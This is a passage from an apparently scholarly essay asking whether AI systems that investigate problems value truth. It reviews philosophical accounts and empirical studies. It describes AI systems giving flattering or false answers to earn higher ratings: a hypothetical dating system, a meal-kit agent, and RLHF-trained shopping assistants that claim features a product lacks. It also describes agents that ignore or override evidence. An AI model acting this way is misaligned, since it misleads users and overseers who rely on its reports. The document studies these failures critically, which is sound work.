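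The halt can't be the result of a calculation. If a system had to work out whether its own reasoning had failed, it would be relying on that same reasoning, and it would need a second process to check the first, then a third to check the second. In the paper's example, an aircraft's instruments contradict one another during a storm. The autopilot keeps optimising with meaningless numbers, whereas a human pilot feels alarm, which interrupts what she is doing.

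According to the paper, RLHF rules out both conditions. The reward model has to combine accuracy, politeness and everything else into one number, because the training method requires a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points and a false answer would please the user enough to earn 101, the system will give the false answer. Developers can raise the penalty for falsehood, but a large enough gain elsewhere will still outweigh it. Prohibitions also never make the system halt, because it always produces whichever output scores best. Even a refusal is just a high-scoring output, which, according to the paper, is why users can sometimes talk a model out of refusing.

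On this view, the debugging agent didn't really retract anything. Once the engineer showed it the log, withdrawing the claim scored better than defending it. If she had liked the first explanation enough, the agent would have kept it.

The argument seems to exclude humans too. People sacrifice accuracy for approval, and evolution shaped them by something like a single score, reproductive success. The paper replies that people optimise, but not in everything they do. Evolution selected for reproduction, but the creatures it produced act on particular adaptations rather than calculating their reproductive success. Some of those adaptations, in the front of the brain, can override the pull of a reward. An executive chasing profits can therefore stop at a moral boundary, even if she doesn't. The paper claims that in an AI system, maximising an objective determines every step.

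The same reply seems to be available for LLMs. In RLHF, the reward changes the model's weights during training. A deployed model doesn't normally consult the reward model before it writes each sentence. It runs the network that training produced, much as a person uses the brain that evolution produced. That network may or may not contain something that stops it from inventing test results, even when the user would like them. The paper argues that anything training produces is still a weighted part of the reward function. This looks like another case of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because it infers how the network works from what its training rewarded.

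The first condition is also too strict. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should break the promise if she has to take an injured stranger to hospital. The promise still binds her even though something more important outweighs it, which is why she owes her friend an explanation. Inquirers often make similar trade-offs. The engineer can't test every record, and she sensibly stops when another hour of testing is likely to reveal too little to justify the time. If this meant that no norm of thoroughness applied to her, no working scientist would be subject to one either.

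The paper concedes that outside observers can establish that a system lacks the required mechanism, but never that it has it. This makes it hard to show that the executive has one. But the paper makes a useful, testable prediction that AI systems will give up accuracy if other rewards are large enough.

### Testing for commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that experimenters can also find out whether a system is committed to a norm. He thinks it would make sense to hold an AI system responsible only if its commitments were strong enough. A commitment is more than a habit of complying. Someone can be committed to fighting climate change while admitting that she does too little, as long as she accepts criticism and is prepared to do better. Someone can also have a tendency without a commitment, as when she is likely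 to become addicted to social media but doesn't think she ought to use it.

He doubts that researchers will be able to read such states from a network's activations in the foreseeable future, so he looks for a pattern in behaviour. He calls the pattern meta-reflection. A system has it with respect to a goal if it keeps doing as well as its limitations allow when those limitations change, and switches strategy when it has to. An experiment would go roughly as follows:

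1. Choose a goal and a measure of success, such as finding the true cause of the crash. The experimenter doesn't need to know whether the system has this goal.
2. Identify constraints, which are facts about the system that hold back its performance, such as the amount of text it can process at once.
3. Add, tighten or remove a constraint.
4. Check whether the system still does as well as anything with its new constraints could do.

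Fleig-Goldstein claims that meta-reflection is both necessary and sufficient for commitment. If a system passes this test however its constraints change, its commitment is absolute. More often it fails under some conditions, and those conditions show how strong its commitment is. For example, one vegan might eat meat when a restaurant offers nothing else, and also when she is starving on a desert island. Another might eat it only on the island. The second is more committed, because everything that defeats her commitment also defeats the first vegan's, but not vice versa. Two people can't be ranked this way if one eats meat only to avoid offending a host and the other eats it only when the menu has nothing else.

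The method can also distinguish a weak commitment from a commitment to a weaker norm. Two people on the island both eat meat, but one thinks it is wrong and the other thinks veganism allows exceptions for survival. If a drug gave them both more willpower, the first might refuse the meat, while the second would keep eating it. Likewise, an agent that stops testing when its budget runs out might be weakly committed to finding the cause, or fully committed to finding it as far as the budget allows. If it stops at the same point after the engineer doubles the budget, neither description fits.

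Fleig-Goldstein counts prompts as interventions because they change the information a model has to work with. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, GPT-3 often agreed, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. He takes this as evidence that GPT-4 has a limited but real commitment to norms of rationality. His example of failure is an image generator that draws an elephant in a room meant to have none, apologises and draws another. Even models released years later have given up true claims when researchers argued with them.

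He can therefore learn very little from the debugging agent's retraction, because GPT-3 also retracted its claim, even though it was true. A useful experiment would give the agent a genuine log in some trials, a log from an unrelated program in others, and sometimes just the words "No, that's wrong". It could also bury the log in hundreds of pages of other text or disable the agent's usual tools. If the agent gave up its claim only when the evidence was good, and found other ways to check when its tools failed, he would say it was committed to finding the right explanation, within the limits the experiment had measured.

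He accepts that this account attributes commitments very widely. A toaster would be committed to toasting bread if it still made toast when unplugged, fetched bread when it had none and ordered more online. Even a stream that flows around an obstacle might have something similar. He thinks these are weak commitments to limited goals. A responsible agent, in his view, needs much stronger ones, which fail only because of constraints that people are willing to excuse or forgive.

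This reply deals with the toaster's lack of responsibility but leaves a problem about norms. A burglar who learns to open every new kind of lock is strongly committed to getting into houses, but it doesn't follow that he ought to get into them. Fleig-Goldstein allows commitments to any end, good or bad. His experiment shows how persistently a system pursues an end, but not why failing would be wrong. He says that observing meta-reflection logically guarantees a commitment, but this holds only if he is right that meta-reflection is sufficient for one.

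The account also doesn't require a system to value truth for its own sake. Fleig-Goldstein says that a machine that recycles only to trick people into trusting it is still committed to recycling, as part of a larger commitment to deceiving them. By the same reasoning, if an agent seeks true diagnoses only to get good ratings, then at least as long as false diagnoses don't get better ratings, it is committed to true ones.

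### Giving and asking for reasons

Inferentialists explain what a claim means by its role in reasoning, which includes what would justify it and what follows from it. The best-known inferentialist is the philosopher Robert Brandom. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) explores his theory as a foundation for understanding LLMs. Brandom treats assertion as a move in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. Muhammad explains in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* that people who give reasons undertake commitments. They can lose their entitlement to a commitment when something incompatible with it comes up, and they are then bound by how they repair or withdraw what they said.

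The agent's retraction fits this description. Tuesday's log is incompatible with its claim, so anyone who had made the claim would have lost their entitlement to it, and the agent withdrew it. But philosophers who draw on Brandom disagree about whether a machine can really make these moves. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) argues that an AI system belongs to the practice if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, however complex its network is. In *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, Sambrotta (2026) replies that current LLMs only conform to regularities that look like rules. He thinks no amount of sophisticated behaviour would be enough, because they lack normative statuses, such as being committed to a claim. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) argue that asserting something is an action, so only a moral agent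 can give or evaluate reasons.

The disagreement partly depends on where these statuses come from. Brandom holds that people create them by treating one another as committed and entitled. The engineer might then give the agent a status by keeping track of its claims and demanding reasons for them, and Sambrotta would need to explain why this doesn't count. If Sparrow et al. are right, it makes no difference how the engineer treats the agent unless the agent can bear moral responsibility. If it can't, the claim about dates of birth was never the agent's to withdraw, and the people who rely on the claim or pass it on must answer for it.

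In the Aeon essay *Geist in the machine*, Wolfendale (2026) takes a position between these views. He thinks saying that a thermostat "decides" to start the boiler is a convenient analogy. A chess program that sacrifices its queen to set a trap looks more like it is actually reasoning, and he is willing to call some machines agents. But he argues that persons also reason about which goals to pursue, and that only beings that make genuine choices can be held to account. He says LLMs don't reliably track whether what they write is true or even consistent. They also don't keep learning as people do, because the training that gives them their main abilities is separate from what they pick up in a conversation.

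Wolfendale nevertheless holds that their outputs are meaningful. In a blog post quoted in Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, he compares the outputs to rumours. Perhaps nobody in particular is committed to a rumour, but people can still ask what it means, whether it is true and how it started. Likewise, the agent's explanation was a meaningful claim about the engineer's program, and she was right to test it against the log, whether or not the agent was committed to it.

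The retraction may not last. If a colleague opens a new session the following week, with no record of what happened, the agent may give him the same explanation it withdrew. A person who did this would be forgetful or dishonest, but Tuesday's log never changed the agent's network. Its developers could solve much of this problem by having the agent keep notes and read them at the start of each session. The agent would then stand by its retraction, but the engineer, not the agent, would still have decided that the crash was worth explaining.

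## Does calling a system an inquirer settle what it is disposed to do?

The engineer may not mind whether the agent or its developers must answer for its claims, but she needs to know how it will behave before she leaves it alone with her program overnight. If the next fault is in code she wrote and is proud of, she wants the agent to tell her. Suppose someone convinces her that the agent is a genuine inquirer. If whatever inquires values truth, as step 1 claims, she might conclude that she has nothing to worry about.

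### A cyclist and her bicycle

Defenders of step 1 think it is necessarily true because it follows from what inquiry is. It doesn't follow that an inquirer could never stop valuing truth. Similarly, it is necessarily true that anyone who is cycling has a bicycle. Ruth is cycling to work, so she has a bicycle, but she doesn't have one necessarily, since she could have sold it last week and taken the bus.

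Logicians write □ for "necessarily". If I(x) means that x inquires and V(x) means that x values truth, step 1 becomes

□∀x(I(x) → V(x))

If an AI system inquires, it follows that the system values truth, but not that it necessarily values truth. That would follow if the system necessarily inquired, which is implausible for software that its developers can retrain.

Step 1 therefore gives no assurance that the agent will still value truth after an update that makes it eager to please. It implies only that if the agent has stopped valuing truth, it has also stopped inquiring, which does little to help an engineer who has received a false report. The same problem can arise between two tasks on the same day, as when the advocate inquired into the farms upstream but not into who poisoned the river.

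The engineer can still learn something from V(a). If the agent's disposition to favour truth is strong enough tonight, it would report any fault it found in her own code tonight.

### No further fact

If a disposition to favour truth is part of what inquiring is, then showing that a system inquires also shows that it has that disposition. Similarly, showing that a powder is soluble in water also shows that it would dissolve if put in water.

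Interpretivism strengthens this case. It holds that to have a belief or desire is to be best interpreted as having it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to what Donald Davidson named "radical interpretation" in 1973. Davidson's interpreter works out what a person believes, wants and means from the person's behaviour alone. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter may use every physical fact about the person.

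Davidson's interpreter follows a principle of charity, reading a speaker's words so that as much as possible of what he says is true. If a stranger says the same word whenever it rains, she takes it to mean rain, because if it meant sunshine he would be wrong every time he said it. Davidson held that a creature can be wrong about some things only if it is right about most, so it cannot have beliefs unless most of them are true.

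Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a similar method for predicting behaviour. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* quotes a 1987 passage in which Dennett describes it. One treats the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. The debugging agent ought to believe what the monitor shows and want to find the fault, so one can predict that it will run whichever test best distinguishes between the remaining explanations.

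*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes two versions of interpretationism. On the constitutive version, having a belief just is being suitably interpretable. So if the best interpretation of the agent is that it wants to find the fault, it makes no sense to add that it might not really want to. On the other version, belief and interpretability always go together, but interpretability isn't what makes something a believer. The paper concludes that all viable interpretationist theories predict that language agents have beliefs and desires.

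But neither Davidson nor Dennett gives a reason to interpret every such agent as valuing truth. Charity makes an agent's beliefs mostly true, but it doesn't make the agent care about truth. A charitable interpreter of the meal-kit agent would credit it with true beliefs about late deliveries and about what the manager hoped to hear. Dennett's method assigns desires partly by purpose, and the developers built that agent to please clients, so an interpreter who followed his method carefully would predict the false report.

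Interpretivists also have to look at a system's behaviour, even if they call it an inquirer. On Chalmers's definition of their view, which DeVita quotes, an interpretation must make sense of what the system does and help predict its further behaviour in a wide range of cases. If the interpretation is that the agent prefers truth to approval, that range has to include cases in which the agent can't have both.

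This is a general difficulty for the argument from ascription, because the more "values truth" means, the more someone has to show about a system's dispositions before calling it an inquirer. If truth is only a standard, the system's answers just have to be capable of being right or wrong. If truth is a regulator, someone must show that different evidence would have led the system to different answers. If truth is a motive strong enough to reassure the engineer, someone must show that the system keeps pursuing it when something else is rewarded more.

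The word "inquirer" works like the word "waterproof" on a watch. A diver learns very little from the label if the factory prints it on every watch that survives a shower, but a great deal if the factory prints it only on watches that have survived a depth of 100 metres. In the second case, she learns more only because someone tested the watch at that depth.

### A hundred pieces of furniture

Suppose an auction house asks two AI systems, A and B, to date 100 pieces of antique furniture. Each system studies photographs of the joints, screws and saw marks, proposes a date and drops it if some detail doesn't fit. Dealers rate the answers, and developers trained both systems on ratings like these. For 80 of the pieces, the dealer has no stake in the date and gives the highest rating to the true date. The other 20 belong to dealers who hope their furniture is older than it is and give the highest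 rating to a date that is too early.

On the first 80 pieces, A and B each give the true date 76 times. On the last 20, A gives the true date 19 times and the flattering one once, while B does the reverse.

If a system counts as an inquirer because it tests its guesses and drops the ones that fail, both systems qualify. A manager who has seen only the 80 answers can predict that each system will be right about 95% of the time when the dealer has no stake, but the label gives her no basis for predicting the other 20. If "inquirer" also means something that prefers truth to a good rating, and she applies it to both systems, she will expect each to get about 19 of those 20 right. She will be right about A but badly wrong about B. This mistake would not come from Step 1, because B was never an inquirer in that sense and she had no grounds for calling it one.

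Suppose she starts with even odds that a given system follows truth rather than ratings. She knows that when the two conflict, a system that follows truth gives the true date 95% of the time, and one that follows ratings does so 5% of the time. When they don't conflict, both kinds of system are equally likely to give any particular answer, so 80 answers about such pieces leave her odds even. If the system then gives the true date for a chair where truth and ratings conflict, that multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, which makes her 95% confident that it follows truth. A second such answer raises the odds to 361 to 1.

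After seeing all 100 answers, she may decide to call A an inquirer but not B. She can then predict how A will date the next chair with a hopeful owner, but she bases that prediction on the 20 answers, and it would be just as good if she had never called A an inquirer.

The 20 answers also don't show whether A would give in if the dealer were the auction house's largest client. And A may be following furniture experts who happened to be right about all 20 chairs, just as a probe may pick up what most people believe instead of what is true. The manager could check this only by giving A pieces that the experts had misdated.

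Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. What someone accepts can vary with what is at stake, whereas belief should respond to the evidence. For example, someone might be willing to date a chair to 1780 for a free leaflet but not for a sale with a money-back guarantee. To tell belief from acceptance, we would have to change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same.

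An interpretivist could object that A and B already differed while they were dating the first 80 pieces. How each would date the other 20 was part of its potential behaviour, so "follows truth" was already the better interpretation of A. This is true if the correct interpretation depends on potential as well as actual behaviour. But the manager had seen only 80 answers, and she couldn't learn the other 20 from a theory of what makes an interpretation correct.

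One could also say that B, like the meal-kit agent, was inquiring throughout, but into what the dealer wanted to hear. It gave the highest-rated date for 76 of the first 80 pieces and 19 of the last 20, so it answered that question correctly 95 times out of 100, as often as A gave the true age. On this description, both systems inquire and follow the evidence, but they give different dates for the same chairs. To predict what an inquirer will say about a chair, the manager has to know which question it is trying to answer.

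### Inferring the rest

A defender of the label could reply that people don't usually wait for cases of conflict before making predictions. A jeweller who recognises gold by its colour and density can predict that it won't rust, because the same underlying structure gives gold all three properties. Similarly, whatever leads a system to test its guesses and drop the ones that fail might also lead it to prefer truth to a good rating. If so, the first 80 answers would be evidence about the other 20.

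This is a reasonable way to argue, and it would change the manager's starting odds. If nine out of ten systems that worked this carefully also followed truth when it conflicted with reward, she could be 90% confident in A before seeing any of the 20. But someone would have to get that figure by testing similar systems in such conflicts. It couldn't come from Step 1, because we can't infer from a claim about what inquiry is how often careful work comes with a preference for truth.

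Our long experience with human investigators is mixed, since Haack's sham reasoners can be very hard-working. The case of B gives a particular reason for caution about AI systems. As long as the true answer usually gets the highest rating, careful testing is as useful to a system that works for ratings as to one that follows truth. Training on ratings could therefore produce the same careful methods in both.

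Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, offer the most ambitious argument of this evidential kind. They defend the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that can know, want and wonder about things. They start by observing that it understands and answers questions. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, that anything that knows things believes them, that answering is an action, and that actions come with intentions and goals.

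They treat these connections as evidence and do not claim that having one state consists in having another. If you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, you reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. They make a similar point against an imagined sceptic, Adam, who grants that the chatbot Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that it knows. They reply that teachers give tests because correct answers are evidence of knowledge, so Adam needs a reason to treat Claude differently.

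Cappelen and Dever also argue directly that ChatGPT aims at truth. Millions of people wrote its training text, mostly intending to say true things. Training then kept the network settings that continued the text well and weakened the ones that did badly. They compare this to how evolution gave the heart its purpose. The philosopher Emma Borg objects that the norm for an LLM's output is plausibility, since LLMs produce falsehoods alongside truths and invent evidence for both. Cappelen and Dever answer that humans are also biased, careless and prone to talk nonsense, yet most theorists still think humans aim at truth.

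This is a fair answer to someone who thinks a few mistakes prove there is no aim. But the more failures an aim is compatible with, the less it helps anyone predict behavior. If a person can aim at truth and still tell a dealer what he wants to hear, then so can B, and the manager can't use the aim to predict what B will say about a chair. The people who wrote the training text also flattered their employers and exaggerated the age of their furniture, and later training on ratings may have rewarded such behavior.

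Cappelen and Dever estimate that people can tell things with minds from things without them with well over 99% accuracy. Even if they are right, and this skill works on LLMs, recognizing that something has a mind is different from judging whether it is honest. Many people have been wrong about whether a used-car dealer was honest about the gearbox, though they never doubted that he had a mind.

Their method doesn't favour calling B an inquirer in the demanding sense. They reverse the sceptic's argument that ChatGPT lacks the concept of truth and so can't really use language. ChatGPT plainly uses language, they say, so if that requires the concept of truth, ChatGPT has the concept. Someone could argue in the same way that B plainly inquires, so it must value truth. But they accept that the reversal is less straightforward if the sceptic has a substantial case, and the 19 flattering dates provide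 one. Anyone who holds on to step 1 should conclude from those dates either that B was not inquiring into the age of the chairs or that "values truth" in step 1 means less than it seemed to.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more modestly that ordinary ways of talking give a defeasible basis for attributing states such as beliefs and desires to LLMs, as long as those states are understood in an undemanding way. The manager may therefore say that B was trying to date the chairs, then take it back when she sees the 20 answers.

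### A trait with exceptions

Schwitzgebel says in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* that beliefs are like personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do, whatever one's brain is like. In the same way, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them and to think less of a friend who does. Schwitzgebel calls this view superficialism because facts near the surface settle what someone believes. He counts Davidson and Dennett as superficialists, but he also includes conscious experience, such as revulsion at the dungarees, among the surface facts.

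Since nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences, he proposes the term "belief*" for a belief that doesn't require consciousness. An LLM believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, uses this to answer questions that depend on it, rarely denies it, and continues to do so unless given new evidence. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then listed the elements in the same reply and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that models of that time had beliefs* about Paris but probably not about manganese's neighbours.

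One could similarly define an "inquirer*" as a system with the behavioural dispositions of an inquirer. Showing that A is an inquirer* would then settle what it is disposed to do, because having those dispositions is all it would take to be one. But showing this would require establishing A's dispositions first, just as establishing that a colleague is an extravert requires some idea of how she behaves among people.

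Schwitzgebel also allows exceptions. A person who finds the dungarees hideous may keep quiet in front of a sensitive friend who has just bought a pair. B's lapses are too frequent to be exceptions of this kind, because it gave in to ordinary ratings 19 times out of 20. If it had given in once, to an unusually large reward, its developers could reasonably say that it values truth but the dealers' hopes got in the way, just as someone who values honesty might lie to a gunman. But a person who lied whenever lying brought a slightly greater reward would not be honest.

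Many systems will be less clear-cut. They will follow the truth when the reward for departing from it is small but not when it is large, or in medicine but not in furniture. Schwitzgebel expects such in-between cases and recommends asking whether an ascription is good enough for the purpose. Calling B an inquirer may do no harm in a museum quiz where nobody owns the furniture, but an auction house that called it one would mislead its buyers.

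### Quasi-desires

Chalmers has proposed a way to use the interpretivists' definitions without accepting their theory. A system has a "quasi-belief" or "quasi-desire" if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing the corresponding belief or desire. He leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires. The manager can then ask whether B has a quasi-desire for true dates without settling whether B has a mind. She would still need the 20 chairs to answer, because the first 80 fit a quasi-desire for true dates and a quasi-desire for high ratings equally well.

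Some critics think the notion is too easy to satisfy. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the people it talked to, yet seems different in kind from an LLM. ELIZA is a good test for a theory of inquiry because it asked so many questions. But it used simple rules to turn people's words into canned replies. If it had wanted to know about someone's mother, it would have noticed when he contradicted himself about her. Interpreting ELIZA as curious therefore leads to bad predictions as soon as the conversation continues, and people notice. In one exchange that Cappelen and Dever mention, a vice-president who didn't know he was talking to ELIZA gave up after four of its sentences and called it ridiculous.

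DeVita objects that quasi-attitudes explain too little and that the psychological words used for them suggest more than is there. He would describe systems by how they process information, replacing a desire, for example, with a state in which a system ranks its possible outputs by some goal and returns the highest. This vocabulary is more neutral, but the manager would still have to find out which goal each system uses. A might rank dates by how well they fit the evidence and B by how well dealers will like them, and on the first 80 pieces both rankings would usually put the same date at the top.

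Looking inside the systems might help, provided that researchers can tell beliefs from goals. Chalmers points out that believing an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal, although a system would represent an earthquake in both cases. Likewise, A may represent the dealer's hope for 1750, so finding that representation in B's network wouldn't show that B was going to act on it. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a long-term project to record a system's most relevant attitudes over time, each labelled by type, such as belief or goal. A good log might reveal B's goal before anyone gave it a chair whose date might disappoint the dealer, though researchers would probably have to check the method on systems whose behaviour in such cases they already knew.

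### Playing an investigator

Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, does not object to saying that a thermostat "thinks" it is cold, because nobody then expects to discuss the weather with it. Attributing human qualities to a machine causes trouble when it creates false expectations about what the machine will do. He suggests thinking of a conversational LLM as playing a part. If the part is a knowledgeable assistant, we can predict the LLM's answers by asking what such an assistant would say, without supposing that the LLM literally believes them.

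Shanahan thinks the difference between playing a part and really doing something shrinks as systems gain ways to check the world and act in it. When an agent playing an assistant sends emails, for example, the emails are real. He is willing to say that, within that narrow context, such an agent fulfils its intentions and meets its goals. But he thinks it has no desires of its own, not even a desire to help. He allows that a longer life and a lasting memory might change this.

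If he is right, neither A nor B literally wants the truth, and on the most demanding reading of step 1 neither is an inquirer. But A gives the true date for 19 of the 20 chairs, and B for only one. A buyer who overpays for a chair because of B's answer loses the same amount whether B wanted a high rating or was playing an expert who wanted one.

Role play also makes predictions less secure. An LLM chooses its words partly at random, so Shanahan describes it as playing a set of characters, all consistent with the conversation so far, rather than one character fixed at the start. After 80 easy pieces, an honest expert and an expert who flatters dealers might both still fit. The system might then act as either one on the next chair, so the manager's uncertainty wouldn't be due only to what she hasn't seen.

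*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the Simons Foundation's announcement of a talk by Chalmers, describes his view that the quasi-agents people talk to are virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. This view makes it even harder to say what has the disposition, because the A that dated the first 100 pieces and the A that a buyer consults tomorrow in a new conversation would be different quasi-agents running on the same model. The manager could learn how alike they are by asking the system to date the same 20 chairs in many new conversations and mentioning in some of them what the owner hopes to hear.

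## How do AI systems treat truth and evidence when set to inquire?

The auction manager learned most from the 20 pieces whose owners hoped for an early date, because only for those pieces could the true answer differ from the one that would earn a good rating. Researchers have begun to test AI systems in similar ways. Some read through the steps an agent took and record what it did with each result. Others change the evidence behind an answer, or train a system to please people, and then check its answers.

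### Results that agents don't use

DENDRAL, a program from 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which show what a molecule's fragments weigh. It generated candidate structures and eliminated those that didn't match the spectrum. Its answers depended on the evidence because its developers had written rules that required this. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) asked whether LLM agents, which have no such rules, treat evidence as carefully.

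The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. In four domains, the agent had to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. In three others, it had to form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, the metal ions in a solution, or a hidden network of resistors from measurements between pairs of points. The eighth domain, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between.

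To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers took a sample of traces, which are complete records of what an agent wrote and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, changes of belief or commitments to an answer. It then linked related steps, such as a test result and the hypothesis it contradicted, and had to quote a passage to support every label and link. The model agreed with human labellers 95.7% of the time on the 25 traces that both labelled, slightly more often than the humans agreed with one another.

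In 68% of traces, the agent gathered a result but did not use it. For example, hydrochloric acid produces a white solid with both silver and lead, but only the lead compound dissolves in hot water. An agent that heats the mixture, records that the solid dissolved and still reports silver has ignored evidence. In 53% of traces, the agent stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in only 7% did it test one hypothesis in several independent ways. It revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in 26% of traces.

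These figures bear on truth as a regulator, but they are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. A trace counts towards the 68% even if the agent ignored only one result out of thirty. The 26% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the evidence contradicted the agent, since an agent whose first guess was right had no reason to revise it.

The agents ignored evidence in 82% of traces in the procedural domains, 66% in planning and 60% in the domains that required hypotheses. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason in the same way whatever the task demands. But the agents ignored evidence less often where it matters more, as one would hope. Many results in a routine procedure need no response, such as a message that a file has been saved, whereas a chemist must notice when a solid dissolves. Still, 60% is a lot when the task is to learn from tests, and in those domains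 the share of traces with an untested hypothesis rose to 63%. Even the best agents scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the ion and molecule tasks.

The researchers also gave agents steps from an earlier successful run to start from. One or two steps were enough to improve results in machine-learning tasks. In tasks that involved identifying ions or molecules, agents improved only if they received almost the whole solution. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that the researchers could explain, while the software around the model accounted for 1.5%. They tested only two kinds of software, but the result suggests that developers can't easily add respect for evidence by changing the software around a model.

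Ríos-García and colleagues say that a human practitioner would adapt to the task, but their main analysis has no human group for comparison. Chemistry students probably overlook some results too. Relying on traces is also a problem, because an agent may use a result without saying so, or describe a careful analysis but take its answer from somewhere else.

### Changing the data

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, get round this problem by altering the data and running the same agent again. They chose 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each of many cells. For every question they made three kinds of altered data:

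- In the first, they shuffled and renamed the cells, which left the evidence as it was.
- In the second, they withdrew the evidence for the correct answer, for instance by deleting the gene in question.
- In the third, they reversed the evidence, for instance by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell, so that the data supported a different option.

They chose a statistic for each question in advance and used it to confirm that every edit had the intended effect. The agents ran on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which are much newer than those in the study of traces. Most agents went through each version three times.

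The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data, only the question and some background. Shuffling the cells changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agents did.

When Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the Claude agents reported in 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question. They still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs. For one question, the agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels. It noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the data and answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left". When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

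Zhang and Li then calculated evidence-grounded accuracy. A correct answer counts only if the agent also changes its answer or reports a problem when the evidence disappears, and switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed. The Claude agents' average fell from 95% to 41%. The most accurate models did worst on this measure:

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
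|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Part of Haiku's lead comes from cases where it changed its answer when the evidence disappeared but did not report that anything was missing. If Zhang and Li also require the agent to report the problem, every model scores between 17% and 28%.

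The agents could follow the data when they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would produce, while accuracy with data barely changed. The Claude agents now followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Their knowledge of biology had apparently made them less likely to follow the data.

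An inquirer who values truth may have good reason not to defer to a dataset that conflicts with what they already know. PECAM1 does mark endothelial cells, and a biologist whose data conflicted with this might reasonably suspect that someone had mixed up the files, since everything she has learned is evidence too. Keeping her answer may be the best way to be right about endothelial cells in general, but if the question is what this dataset shows, she should answer from the dataset. In both cases, she should mention the conflict.

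Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, and that agents followed a reversal only slightly more often, in 67% of runs, when it looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cells. These are good replies, but the agents did give some sign of the problem. They had to state whether the data supported their answer, and only 13% of runs that kept the original answer after a reversal claimed full support, compared with 84% of runs that followed the new evidence.

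The results for withdrawn evidence are weaker because the agents had to pick an option, so they may have been guessing. When Zhang and Li let the agents answer that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents gave the original answer less than half as often after the evidence was withdrawn, and did just as well as before on intact data.

The scoring is a more serious worry. A benchmark marks answers against a fixed key, so nearly nine times out of ten, an agent that follows reversed evidence scores lower than one that ignores it. Two LLMs that read the agents' working and graded it against the same key did no better. If developers trained agents on such scores, with data that sometimes contradicted the key, they would be rewarding agents for ignoring the data.

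### When a customer would prefer a yes

Unlike Zhang and Li's agents, the assistants in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had a customer to please. The paper takes its subject from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

In their main test, an assistant helps a customer shop for a product with a particular feature, such as a phone with 5G. The customer can see the prices but not the specifications. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest item had the feature, told it that the item lacked the feature, or told it nothing about the feature. They used 1,200 scenarios in all three conditions and compared small Llama models before and after a round of RLHF (training on ratings) that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

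When its information indicated that the item lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that the item had it in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Users were much happier after the training, and over 80% of responses received a perfect rating.

To measure indifference, Liang and colleagues compare what a model claims with what it believes. They put each statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and take the probability of its first token as its belief, *p*, between 0 and 1. Its claim, *y*, is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that the statement is false. The Bullshit Index is

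BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

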